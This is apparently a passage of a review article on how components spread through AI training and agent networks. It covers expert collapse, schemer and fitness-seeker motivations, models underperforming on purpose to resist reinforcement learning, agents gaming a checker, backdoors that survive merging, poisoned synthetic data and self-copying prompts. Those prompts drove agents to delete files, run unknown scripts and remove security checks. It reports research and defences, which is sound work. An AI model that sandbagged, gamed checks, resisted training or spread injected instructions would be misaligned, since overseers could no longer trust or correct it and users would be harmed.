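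*Pruning as Evolution* (Shah and Khan, 2026) takes the comparison with populations further by giving every neuron a "population mass" that multiplies its output and changes under selection. Shah and Khan tested this on a network with 768 removable neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The full network was about 98% accurate. Removing 35% of the neurons after training lowered this to about 95.5%, and removing half lowered it to about 88%. But Shah and Khan chose the selection rule, so the experiment tests a method for shrinking networks, not whether neurons in ordinary training behave like populations.

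### Expert collapse and load balancing

Competition can also leave a network worse off. A *mixture-of-experts* model has layers with several interchangeable subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. Leaving most experts idle for each token reduces the computation needed to run a large model. But the optimiser trains an expert only on the tokens it receives, so an idle expert doesn't learn.

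In *expert collapse*, a few experts end up with almost all the tokens. An expert that starts slightly better, or that the router happens to score higher, receives more tokens and so more training. It improves, and the router learns to send it even more tokens.

Suppose a router sends 55% of tokens to the first of two identical experts. Each round, the odds that it chooses the first expert are multiplied by e^(2d), where d is the first expert's share minus the second's. The first expert's share then rises to 60%, 69%, 83% and 95% over four rounds. The second expert could have become just as good, but it received less and less training.

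The replicator equation does not capture this because it assumes that every subnetwork's usefulness affects its growth, whereas behind a router only the chosen experts' usefulness does. The favoured expert is still not clearly selfish, since it attracts tokens by lowering the loss on the tokens it already has. But its success also keeps the other experts untrained, which does not help the model. A small early advantage can therefore produce a worse model even though each update, taken alone, reduces the loss.

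Engineers prevent collapse by *load balancing*. One common method adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to:

N Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts, the sum is 4 × 4 × ¼ × ¼ = 1 if the split is even and 4 if one expert gets everything. The optimiser can reduce the penalty by making the router less likely to choose an overloaded expert. Another method gives each expert a handicap in the router's choice, raising it when the expert is overloaded and lowering it when the expert is idle.

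Load balancing works like a suppressor, because a mechanism elsewhere in the model stops an expert from turning past success into an ever larger share of tokens. But too strong a penalty can send a token to a worse expert when the best one is already heavily used.

### Which habits reinforcement learning strengthens

In reinforcement learning, the model's own behaviour produces the data it learns from. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the term "cognitive patterns" for the computations that influence a model's actions. One example is a circuit that makes an AI more likely to pick up trash it sees. Training strengthens this circuit if picking up trash earns a high reward.

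To predict which patterns gain influence, the essay draws a causal graph that runs from a pattern's actions, through reward, to its influence once developers deploy the model. In the simplest version, three kinds of pattern do equally well:

- *Fitness-seekers* aim at reward, or at something else close to the cause of their own selection.
- *Schemers* earn reward only as a means to a long-term goal.
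- *Kludges* are collections of narrow habits that together produce high-reward behaviour in training.

The motivation developers intended may do worse than any of these. If some of a program's tests are incorrect, a model motivated only to write correct code scores lower than one that also satisfies the incorrect tests.

Patterns that gain influence only through reward are not selfish. An *influence-seeker*, a type of fitness-seeker, comes closer because it chooses actions to preserve its own influence. If developers test a model by offering a high reward for a harmful action, a reward-seeker takes the action, while an influence-seeker gives up the reward to avoid retraining. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) argues, in an analysis it describes as speculative, that present reward hacking increasingly looks like fitness-seeking.

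The model's predictions have important limits. What a network learned before reinforcement learning still affects its behaviour, and simpler or faster patterns may have an advantage. Developers also test AIs and change the training when they dislike the results. The simple causal graph leaves out any conclusions an AI might reach by reflecting on its own aims, which could become the main influence on the motives of more capable systems. It also does not handle *path dependence* well, where early habits determine what an AI learns later. For example, an AI that gets caught cheating a few times may stop cheating and never discover a subtler method that would have received more reward.

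### When behaviour chooses the data

In reinforcement learning, path dependence can preserve a habit in a way that gradient descent on fixed data does not, because the model learns slowly from actions it rarely tries. Suppose a model tries an action with probability q, and that action earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the expected push towards the action is proportional to q(1 − q). This is 0.25 when q is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when q is 0.001, so the model learns the action about 250 times more slowly.

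GRPO, a widely used training method, scores each attempt relative to others at the same task, so the model learns nothing from reward when all attempts score the same. When q is 0.001, all attempts fail in 99.2% of groups of eight. A habit that stops the model from trying an alternative can therefore survive even if the alternative is much better. This doesn't require any intention. Engineers already add randomness to the model's choices to reduce the problem.

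In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) studied a deliberate version, in which a model strategically changes what it tries in order to influence the outcome of training. They distinguish this from gradient hacking in the narrow sense of manipulating the loss landscape, because the model manipulates the training data. It counts as gradient hacking under the broader definition, but it concerns a whole model's strategy rather than competition between subnetworks.

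Jang and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned language models to follow strategies for underperforming on certain biosecurity or AI research tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to bring the hidden ability back. The models resisted this training, and their scores on the targeted tasks stayed low while they still performed well on related ones. In earlier work that the paper cites, models had learned to imitate a weaker model unless they saw a password, and reinforcement learning mostly recovered the ability. So resistance seems to depend on what kind of underperformance a model has learned.

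The team also tested whether current leading models would think of this without such fine-tuning. When they had enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about limiting their exploration. They did so more often when they found the information in their surroundings than when it was in the system prompt. They were capable of the strategic reasoning but lacked a strong tendency to act on it. The experiment therefore shows that a model with the right habits can resist reinforcement learning, but not that training produces those habits by itself.

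Monitors could detect the planted behaviour, whether they read the models' reasoning or saw only their actions. Adding random noise to the weights could also detect it. Fine-tuning on harmless examples of the tasks done properly quickly restored the hidden abilities. The theory predicts this, because fixed examples contain the actions that the model had avoided, so gradient descent can make those actions more likely.

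## Training methods that copy models, prompts and data

Developers combine gradient descent, which copies nothing by itself, with procedures that copy models, prompts and data. They duplicate promising models partway through training, evolve prompts and agent programs by copying and altering the best ones, train new models on the output of old ones, and average several models into one.

### Population-based training

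*Population-based training* trains many networks in parallel, each with its own *hyperparameters*, which are settings such as the learning rate. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the usual cycle. After a fixed number of steps, a program scores all the networks, replaces the weights and settings of the worst 20% with those of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to the settings.

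According to *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), the method raised a game-playing system from 93% to 106% of human performance with 40 learners. When a learner explored a game well by luck, its copies soon replaced other learners in the population. Any settings that hadn't contributed to its success would be copied too, as hitchhikers.

The program compares only recent scores, which biases it towards short-term gains. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) warns that this can lower performance later in training. For example, cutting the learning rate often improves the score at once because the weights fluctuate less, but good hand-tuned schedules keep the rate high for much of the run. A learner that cuts it early can win the next comparison, and its copies then replace learners that would eventually have done better. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based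 Training* (2025) addresses this by comparing some groups of learners less often than others.

Population-based training can select for reward over a longer horizon than developers intended, even if that horizon is still short. In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a learner repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point on the current move and raises it by one point on the next. A learner that always cooperates scores 0 per move, and one that always defects scores −0.5. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, and ordinary training produced defectors. When they added population-based training with large populations, the learners often cooperated.

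The same foresight that leads to cooperation would be unwelcome in a news recommender, which can score better by making its users more predictable. In a simulated recommender, population-based training improved accuracy sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60%.

Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented the effect in the game by switching each learner to a different copy of the game after every move. When a learner cooperated, the benefit went to the next learner to use that copy, so cooperators no longer outscored their rivals. The same method did not work well in the recommender.

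The program in these experiments copies whole learners, so no part of a learner spreads at the expense of the rest. Cooperation raises the score the program uses to choose which learners to copy, though the developers didn't realise what that score would favour.

### Breeding prompts and agent programs

*Promptbreeder* (2023) evolves prompts instead of weights. Each unit in its population usually contains two task-prompts, which tell a language model how to approach a problem, and a mutation-prompt, which tells it how to rewrite a task-prompt. The system keeps units that score well on test problems and also rewrites the mutation-prompts.

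A mutation-prompt therefore spreads when the task-prompts beside it do well. This normally favours instructions that produce good rewrites, which serves the host's objective. In principle, a mutation-prompt could also last as a hitchhiker, by leaving the task-prompts in a high-scoring unit almost unchanged.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved programming agents built around language models with fixed weights. Their system keeps an archive of agents and picks a parent from it in each round, favouring agents with high test scores and few existing offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own tests, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent joins the archive only if it still runs and can still edit code. This rule would have excluded the sterile mutant that destroyed one of Hintze's populations.

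After 80 rounds, performance on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The improvements also carried over when the agents ran on a different language model: the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. Much of the inherited code was therefore useful. But the system copies each agent's code as a whole, so useless code in a successful ancestor also reaches its descendants unless a later edit removes it.

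In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues bred agents to stop inventing tool results, a fault in which the language model makes up a tool's output without calling the tool. A checking program inserted markers whenever an agent really used a tool, then looked for imitations of those markers in the agent's own text. The researchers describe one agent that raised its score without solving the underlying problem. Such gaming happened more often when the agents could see the checking code. This is reward hacking by a whole agent, and the gamed score was also used to choose parents.

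The agents could not alter the program that chose parents and maintained the archive. Hyperagents and Gödel Agent loosen some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes both as systems whose procedure for making modifications can itself be edited. Code in such a system has more ways to affect its own copying, as Eurisko's rules did before Lenat prevented them from changing part of the program. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead changes the standard of selection. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides evolution by measuring how productive a whole branch of the family tree is.

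### Selection by alignment tests

Developers also choose between models by testing whether they behave as intended. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models this as selection on beliefs. Each belief has a signal, which is how good it looks on the test, and a true value, which is how good its effects are. Models whose beliefs look better have more offspring. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

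If signals and values follow a standard two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is:

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This is 25% when signal and value are unrelated, and still 10% when ρ is 0.8.

Eicher also ran a version with separate clusters of benign, neutral and deceptive beliefs. When 10% of the starting beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, about 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. Some of that increase is probably due to how the simulation counts deceptive beliefs, since the neutral cluster lies close to zero and some of its beliefs also have a positive signal and a slightly negative value. In another version, offspring sometimes swapped an inherited belief for a random one, and stronger selection produced much higher test scores but slightly lower true value.

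These beliefs spread by helping whole models pass the test, so they are not selfish in the sense used here, even if they are harmful outside the test. Beliefs that look bad on the test can also spread when they occur in the same models as beliefs that look good. The results depend on distributions that Eicher chose, so they show what imperfect tests could favour, not how often real training produces deceptive models.

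### Traits that pass through a teacher's output

Distillation can copy a behaviour without copying the rest of the model, which is a requirement for separate copying. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that it can also copy behaviours that don't appear in the training data, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When asked, the student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or reasoning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates it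 on seven further tasks and notes that misalignment can also pass to a student this way.

Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why unrelated data can be enough when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher has moved from those weights by a small amount d, which reduced its loss on the trait. For any input, let J be the list of slopes that relate each weight to the model's output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, it moves by:

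s = ηJᵀJd

The overlap between the two movements is:

d · s = η|Jd|²

This is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher along the direction that produced the trait. Suppose the teacher changed only the first of two weights, by 0.1, and the slopes for some input are 1 and 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student changes the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 0.02. It moves towards the teacher on the first weight, which is the one that matters for the trait, even if the input was a list of numbers.

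The proof covers a single small training step, so *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examines longer training in a small image-recognition network. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a more specific explanation for language models, in which the student mainly learns a steering vector, a fixed direction in its internal activity that shifts its behaviour.

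### Does the student need the same starting point?

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a trait passed only between models that shared a starting point or already behaved very similarly. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is required, because without one the same biases don't correspond to the same patterns of numbers in both models.

Newer experiments show that it helps a great deal but is not essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared students of trait-carrying teachers with control students that had learned from a neutral model's numbers. They counted the runs in which the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did:

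| Relation of student to teacher | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance alone would rarely have put more than about 4% of runs above every control. In some models, much of the signal may lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, and these still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in another family, OLMo.

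Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Transfer was strongest with an add-on of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It usually weakened or disappeared when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all the weights of a small model, so the effect is not confined to LoRA.

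Some traits transfer more easily than others. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, a preference for cats or eagles transferred at some add-on sizes, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. If models had many such quirks, repeated distillation could favour the ones that transfer most easily, whether or not they were useful. Researchers gave the teacher models these traits, although no one designed the way the traits transfer.

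### Repeated training on model output

A trait must survive more than one round of copying to spread far. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten generations in three lineages. Each student was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. The first teachers mentioned owls in all of their answers to questions about animals. The share fell to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth generation. The untreated base model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

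When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the direction associated with the preference for owls. Adding that shift to the untreated base model made it mention owls, so a trait can persist in a lineage after a simple behavioural test no longer detects it.

A strong trait can also hinder its own spread. Vo and colleagues trained two more teachers with larger add-ons, and owls appeared in 72–83% of their replies to the number task. The filter discarded most of those replies, and the resulting students hardly showed the preference. This may be partly because the students had less training data.

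The three lineages never exchanged data, so the experiment resembles clonal inheritance. Real models often learn from several predecessors, which corresponds to outcrossing in Hickey's argument about transposons. It is an open question whether a trait in one predecessor would be diluted or reinforced.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied traits that are visible in the training text, such as superstitious optimism. They too restarted from the original model each time. The traits mostly faded or stayed level. Only 12 of the 270 runs that used free-form documents amplified a trait by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Small changes could reverse the outcome. In one chat experiment, 24 starting examples amplified the trait, while 26 led to a score near zero by the sixth cycle. Amplification also tended to ruin the writing, and one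 model ended up producing mostly emojis associated with luck.

The result changed when Roe and colleagues used preference training, which makes one kind of response more likely than another. They marked the latest model's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, traits could grow reliably to an extreme. Restarting from the original weights mostly prevented this. The researchers caused the growth deliberately by imposing the preference for recent output.

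### Planted content in synthetic data

An attacker may plant text in a model's training data and hope that it reaches later models through *synthetic data*, which is training data written by a model. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary planted content appeared in less than 0.1% of the synthetic examples, even when the attack on the first model had worked well.

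The reason is that developers generate synthetic data by asking a wide range of questions, and very few concern the planted topic. In the question collections Liang and colleagues examined, at most 0.24% were relevant. Attackers don't control the questions, so planting more of the same content doesn't help them.

The researchers then built a version intended to appear in answers to unrelated questions. It appeared much more often in the synthetic data, and attacks on the next model succeeded about as often as on the first. Its direct effect on the first model was slightly weaker.

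This comparison comes close to the counterfactual test for selfishness. The ordinary and purpose-built versions aim at the same harmful effect, but only the purpose-built one has a feature that promotes its own copying, and only that one spreads well. As with an attacker's worm, this shows that the channel can carry selfish components, but it doesn't show that they arise there by themselves.

### Merging models

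*Model merging* combines the weights of several models, usually versions of the same base model. Developers use it to improve performance on one task or to combine skills from several tasks (*Backdoor Vectors*, 2025). The merged model can inherit part of a source model's learned behaviour without being a complete copy of it.

Simple averaging of model weights dilutes any change that only some of the models have. If one of five models has a particular change to its weights, the merged model has that change at a fifth of its strength. After another merge with four models that lack it, a twenty-fifth remains. Genes aren't diluted this way because offspring inherit a gene whole or not at all. To spread through repeated averaging, a component would have to work at very low strength or regain its strength during later training.

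A planted component can survive at least one merge. *BadMerging* (2024) describes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, designed to survive when models are merged in different proportions. One contributed model was enough to compromise the merged model. The attack worked much better than existing backdoors, probably largely because it was designed to survive merging.

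### AI judges that prefer their own output

Developers often use a language model to decide which responses are good enough to train on. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that strong AI judges agree with human preferences about 80% of the time but favour text they recognise as their own. Such text is more predictable to the judge, and more predictable text gets higher scores. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a linear correlation between how well a model recognises its own output and how strongly it favours that output.

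Hiding the author's name does not remove a model's bias toward its own answers, according to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025). The paper also separates legitimate self-preference, where other judges agree that the model's answer is better, from illegitimate self-preference. The distinction matters because a good model should often prefer its own answers to a worse model's.

This resembles meiotic drive because a trait can bias the step that decides whether it gets copied. Suppose a share p of candidate answers has a certain style, and a judge keeps one answer from each random pair. When only one answer has the style, the judge picks it with probability k. If all the judges share this bias, the new share is:

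p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)k

This is the earlier equation for a harmless drive gene. With k = 0.6, a style grows from 1% to about 1.2% in one round. It could still spread if people threw out less than a sixth of the answers that had it, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1.

The outcome is different if the judges come from the same population as the answers and each prefers its own kind equally strongly. The change per round is then:

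Δp = p(1 − p)(2k − 1)(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below one half, so a rare style disappears and a common one takes over. Drive genes can spread when they are rare, whereas mutual self-preference would entrench whatever is already common. A single judge shared by many developers would be closer to a drive gene.

Whether the style is selfish depends on the host's objective. If the objective is only to satisfy the judge, a style that pleases the judge serves it by definition. But if the company ultimately keeps models that people rate highly, the style can become more common in the training data without improving those ratings.

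Models' preference for their own output arose without anyone designing it, but one biased verdict doesn't show that a trait will spread over repeated rounds. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites evidence that the bias grows when models repeatedly refine their own answers. Roe and colleagues showed that consistently favoring recent output in preference training can amplify a trait over many rounds, but the researchers supplied that preference themselves. An experiment in which a judge model's own bias drove the whole cycle would connect the two findings.

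### The procedures and the five conditions

The table applies the five conditions for selfish spread to each procedure. The hosts are whole models or agents, except in *Promptbreeder*, where each host is a group of prompts.

| Procedure | Separate copying | Inheritance | Influence on own copying | Movement between hosts | Speed | Evidence for spread without benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
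| Population-based training | No | Yes | Through the host's score | No, whole hosts are replaced | No copying inside hosts | Argued, for hitchhiking settings |
| *Promptbreeder* | Mostly no | Yes | Through the unit's score | Not shown | Not shown | Argued, for idle mutation-prompts |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No | Yes | Through the host's score | No | No copying inside hosts | Argued, for useless inherited code |
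| Selection by alignment tests | No | Yes | Through the host's score | No | No copying inside hosts | Simulated, for hitchhiking beliefs |
| Subliminal learning | Yes | Yes, but it fades | Yes, and some traits pass more easily | Yes | Not shown | Observed, with planted traits |
| Planted content in synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the purpose-built version | Yes | Not shown | Observed, with a planted component |
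| Merging | Yes | Diluted | Yes, in the purpose-built backdoor | Yes | Not shown | Observed, with a planted component |
| Self-preferring judges | Yes, through the data they select | Yes | Yes | Yes, if other models train on that data | Not shown | Undesigned bias observed; repeated spread argued |

Speed is the hardest condition to establish because it requires hosts that compete while components move between them. An experimenter could train several families of models on a shared pool of answers selected by a judge from one family. Developers would expand the families that did best on tasks graded by people. If the judge's style became more common overall while the families with more of it shrank, the style would have spread despite selection against the hosts that carried it most.

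## Prompts and ideas that agents pass to one another

Agents can copy text to one another while they work, without any change to their models' weights. Since 2024, several experiments have produced texts that spread among agents this way. People or outside programs designed these texts or selected them for their ability to spread, so the experiments can show that such texts survive, but not that they arise on their own.

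### Two ways of copying

In some systems, the software saves incoming text word for word in a shared store, and a retrieval program later copies it into other agents' prompts. The text can reach many agents whether or not any of them accept it. In other systems, an agent has to read the text, accept the idea or goal in it, and pass it on. The agent may reword the text or refuse to repeat it, so this kind of spread depends on persuasion.

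The early demonstrations relied mainly on the software around the model to copy the prompt. PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on AI systems, dates an exercise with a worm called Morris II to March 2024. Later that year, Lee and Tiwari (2024) introduced Prompt Infection, in which a malicious prompt copies itself across connected agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) classes both as attacks in which the architecture does the copying. It also describes strings that force a model to repeat them as soon as it reads them. These strings spread well but leave the agent unable to do anything else.

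A bias can also spread without exact copying or persuasion. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) prompted one agent with tokens that had no obvious connection to a concept but biased the model towards it. The bias then passed through a network of six agents in ordinary conversation, weakening along the way but persisting. This is much like subliminal learning, in which traits pass from a teacher model to a student model.

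### When a chain dies out

The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new agents that catch a text from one agent that already has it. If an agent messages c others, and each catches the text with probability p, then:

R = c × p

Suppose each carrier messages five other agents, and each message has a probability p of 0.15 of producing a new carrier. Then R, the average number of new carriers per carrier, is 5 × 0.15 = 0.75. Starting from one carrier, the next three generations average 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42 carriers. The chain dies out after an average total of 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 carriers, including the first.

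If each carrier contacts more than 1/p others, R is above 1 and the text can spread exponentially while there are new agents to reach. It may still die out early by chance. With five contacts and p = 0.3, for example, R is 1.5, but the text still has about a 32% chance of dying out.

The formula assumes that p stays the same from one agent to the next and that every contact is new. But rewording can change p, and contacts overlap in a small team, where the first carrier may already have messaged everyone.

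### A team of six agents

*Mind Viruses* (Anthropic and its fellowship programme, August 2026) is the most detailed study of how agents spread ideas by persuasion. Papadopoulos and colleagues define a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because agents that adopt it pass it on.

In their first experiment, six agents shared a coding project for 30 turns each. Five of them took tasks from a queue, wrote code and kept memory files. The sixth had a system prompt that gave it an ideology and a drive to spread it, and it could only send messages. The researchers tested four ideologies. They regarded concern for whales and concern for AI welfare as benign, and the supremacy of one country (China, the United States or Germany) and the supremacy of AI over humans as misaligned.

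An outside program bred the prompts. It used the language model Kimi K2.5 to rewrite a pool of candidates, then kept the ones that spread best to the other agents.

To measure infection, the researchers warned each agent that its context was about to disappear and gave it one last turn to write in its memory file. Another model then graded the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. This scale measures belief better than it measures copying. In the whale experiment, an agent that retold the story and passed it on scored 1, while an agent that developed its own arguments for protecting whales could score 3 without telling anyone.

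The benign ideologies spread in nearly all the models tested. AI welfare did not spread in DeepSeek V3.2, apparently because the model failed to write to its memory file. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

How the agents were connected also made a large difference. In the main version, the first agent could message all five others, so the text only had to persuade agents that received it directly from the source. In a second version, the first agent could message only one other, which could then message the rest. Few agents adopted the ideologies in this version, because the text usually failed to spread from the second agent to the others. The program had bred the texts in the first network, where a text could score well without any recipient passing it on.

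Infection often changed what the agents did. In one trial, Haiku agents started writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no email. Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy often wrote files or scripts to preserve and spread it. More harmful actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials an agent tried to send a command to the server's cloud settings. In trials with the misaligned ideologies, agents also discussed converting or "purging" teammates that had not joined, even when both agents in the conversation had started out uninfected.

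The experiment did not replace teams that neglected their work. A company that compared its teams by finished code would probably have shut some of them down, so the results don't show whether such a text could spread faster than the teams carrying it are shut down.

### A chain of agents that forget

The second experiment tested whether a text could keep spreading after its first carrier was gone. Agents met in pairs for ten turns each, and the software then erased their context, leaving only their files. One of these, the identity file, described the agent's goals and character. The software inserted it into the system prompt at the start of every session, and the agent could rewrite it. The design came from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents.

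The researchers put a text in the first agent's identity file and had the agent meet several clean agents in separate sessions. Each agent that caught the text then met new clean agents in the next round, or hop. The share of clean agents infected at each hop is an estimate of p.

Two of the misaligned texts from the coding team failed to infect even the first clean agent. Three others lasted ten hops, but the agents carrying them showed little sign of the original ideology when questioned. The researchers therefore bred new texts on two-hop chains, and some of these kept most of their ideology over ten hops.

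Other texts lost their ideology but kept spreading just as well. One about AI rights turned into a practice in which each agent agreed to treat the next as real. Another, about American dominance, became a text about the type of computer the agents ran on. These texts nearly fit the definition of a selfish component, because the part that caused copying survived while the belief the researchers had planted faded.

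The text drifted mainly because agents merged it with the helpful character described in their identity files and paraphrased it in ways they found more acceptable. Breeding made copying more accurate by favouring texts that included a request for exact copies.

### Actions that spread with the text

The researchers also bred texts that told agents to save an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly add a mark to files in a code project, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four texts spread among both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash agents. A fifth text, meant to steal secrets, had some success with Gemini but failed completely with Haiku.

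Infection rates fell a little at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. They depended heavily on where the agent kept the text:

| Carrier | Target caught the text | Carrier failed to pass it on | Target refused or otherwise failed to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, text in identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, text only in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

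Of the later carriers, 88% had the text in their identity files. Averaging over both groups gives a p of about 0.50, so each carrier would need slightly more than two contacts for the number of carriers to grow. But this assumes that all agents are equally susceptible. If only 30% of the agents in a network ran susceptible models and the rest were immune, p would fall to 0.15, and five contacts per carrier would no longer be enough.

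Papadopoulos and colleagues then followed the four action texts for 20 hops without any outside program rewriting them. The agents sometimes changed the wording, and only the versions that infected another agent continued. Variants of two of the texts soon died out, and most surviving copies were identical to the original. The other two texts accumulated changes. When the researchers tested the surviving variants on 50 new agents each, some spread better than the original.

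This part of the study is the closest to natural selection, since agents produced both the variation and the copies, but the evidence is weak. With 50 agents, an infection rate near one half has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and the best of several variants can look better by luck. The study also had no neutral condition, without selection. The researchers planted the original texts and deleted all other files between hops, so the texts could spread only through the identity file.

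### Which agents were susceptible

More capable models were not always more resistant. Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action texts. Even when the researchers planted a text in its identity file, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its identity file was empty. But GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action texts as the much smaller Haiku. Developers have since released newer models, so this ranking may be out of date.

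Agents with empty identity files were infected more often, but a detailed personality gave little protection. An agent playing a pirate accepted the installation script in character. Agents with coding tasks spread the texts less, mainly because infected agents worked on their project files instead of passing the texts on. Infection fell substantially when the opening prompt described the conversation as part of a social network, because agents then treated the messages as less trustworthy.

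### A short warning

The strongest protection was a paragraph added to the identity file, with a warning that some other agents had caught self-spreading ideas and an instruction to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. This almost completely stopped the action texts. In many cases, the protected agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the self-spreading text from its identity file, so the protection spread too.

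The researchers then tried to breed texts that could get past the warning. They tested more than 150 over 15 generations, all on Haiku, and none spread beyond one hop. One text made a single hop about 5% of the time. With five contacts per carrier, that would give an R of 0.25.

The warning probably worked so well because these texts had to ask agents openly to pass them on. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that when the request became less clear, agents stopped passing the text on. By the counterfactual test, this suggests that the texts were selfish. It also means that a text could not avoid the warning by dropping the request and still spread. A hidden bias like the one in *Thought Virus* contains no such request, so the same warning might not help against it.

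### The "viral persona"

Many of the bred texts sounded alike, even when one was about whales and another about German supremacy. Their common themes were resonance and echoes, consciousness that must survive a loss of memory, secret protocols, and "nodes" in a science-fiction network. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this recurring style a viral persona.

This style could have come from selection, if agents were more likely to pass on texts written in it. To check, the researchers asked Kimi K2.5 for new texts and compared them with the successful bred ones. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 96% of the new texts and 99% of the bred ones, talk of resonance in 29% and 22%, and talk of a coming "convergence" in 50% and 14%. Most of the style was therefore there before selection began. Part of it came from the wording of the request, because the share of new texts about consciousness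 fell to 53% when the researchers removed phrases about memory loss and similar matters.

Most other models produced similar themes when asked for self-spreading texts, although Llama 3.3 largely did not. So the viral persona is mostly a bias in how models write, like the bias in the earlier example of a model that makes every prompt it rewrites more polite.

The style may still help texts spread a little. When the researchers had a model rewrite the texts without it, the misaligned ideologies generally spread less well, but one spread better, and the action texts mostly spread about as well as before. In a separate test, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with the style in two models. Strengthening it made the models more likely to contact another agent, but the texts used to find the pattern may also have contained stronger appeals to spread, which could explain the effect.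 Similar themes appear in personas that spread through human users, where selection works differently.

### Self-copying injections at OpenAI

A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in an email or other material that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it came from its user. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the injections led agents both to carry out an attacker's task and to copy the injection into their own output.

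OpenAI found self-copying prompt injections in June with GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models so that developers can train them to resist. OpenAI describes it as working towards a goal by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's post, OpenAI added to that goal a requirement that the injection make the target model repeat it in a public output channel. OpenAI therefore directed GPT-Red to search for self-copying text, much as Papadopoulos and colleagues did with their program.

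The injections worked in simulated email, file and Slack tasks. In one case an agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the injection into a file, and in another an agent removed a security check from a program. The targets in the email and file tests were research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, while the Slack test used GPT-5.5. OpenAI's examples show one agent making a copy, not a chain of agents, so they don't provide a reproduction number. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations.

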